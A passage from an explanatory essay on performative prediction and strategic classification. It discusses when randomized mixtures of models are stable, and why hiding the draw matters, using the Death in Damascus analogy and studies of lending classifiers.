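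So a developer can't count on a stable mixture when choosing among a few fixed models if people see which one is in use, or when the loss isn't convex. In Farina and Perdomo's nonconvex example, with the loss 1 − (z − θ)² and the data value z = θ, every mixture has a gap of at least ¼.

Hiding which model was drawn can solve both problems. In the same example, suppose people know only the odds and react to the average model. If the developer chooses between models 0 and 1 by tossing a fair coin, the data value is always ½. Both models then have a loss of ¾, and no other model has a lower loss, so the mixture is exactly stable. This loss is also lower than the loss of 1 that every model has when people see which model is used.

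The same method works for any finite list of models, however complicated, because the developer can treat the odds as the parameters. Odds can always be averaged, and the average loss is linear in them, so it is convex even if the models are neural networks. If the data change continuously with the odds, some fixed odds are exactly stable, by the existence theorem for single models. If the data jump as the odds change, the developer can randomize between nearby odds, as in the last row of the table.

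A developer with five neural networks could also deploy any weighted average of their predictions. Squared loss is convex in the averaging weights, so the theorem on stable mixtures applies to these combined models even when people see the weights. Averaging doesn't work if the output has to be a decision, because the average of accepting and rejecting an applicant is a probability of acceptance, and the decision still has to be drawn at random.

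A draw also has to stay hidden long enough to matter. If a lender picks one model at random each year, its decisions will gradually reveal which one it picked, and applicants can adapt to it. Drawing a model separately for each applicant reveals much less. Bell and colleagues think hidden draws are realistic for AI systems, because someone with a system's source code could work out its odds while the system still acted at least pseudo-randomly.

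Research on strategic classification, where people change their features to get a favourable decision, already separates these cases. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) distinguishes a "fractional model", in which applicants respond to the odds, from one in which they respond only after the institution reveals the classifier it has drawn.

Revealing the draw isn't always as harmful as it is in Damascus. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) analyses an institution that announces its odds, faces an applicant whom an opponent has chosen in advance, and only then draws a classifier and shows it to the applicant. The researchers were surprised to find that showing the classifier could help the institution beat a lower bound on its errors. The results probably differ because Death wants to be wherever the man is, whereas applicants want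 to be accepted, and their response to the classifier need not make it wrong.

Even with hidden draws, the best odds may not be stable. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, measure a classifier by its accuracy minus what qualified people spend on changing their features. They show that maximizing this measure requires randomizing, but that the random classifier is not a stable best response for the institution, because once people have adapted to its odds, the institution would do better to switch to another classifier. In Death in Damascus, by contrast, the even mix is both the best policy and a ratifiable one.

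Braverman and Garg point out that it is hard to make institutions keep to a particular random rule, especially when several compete. They suggest making the features noisier instead. For example, a lender might see only a noisy version of an applicant's record, so it would have no exact record to use once people had adapted.
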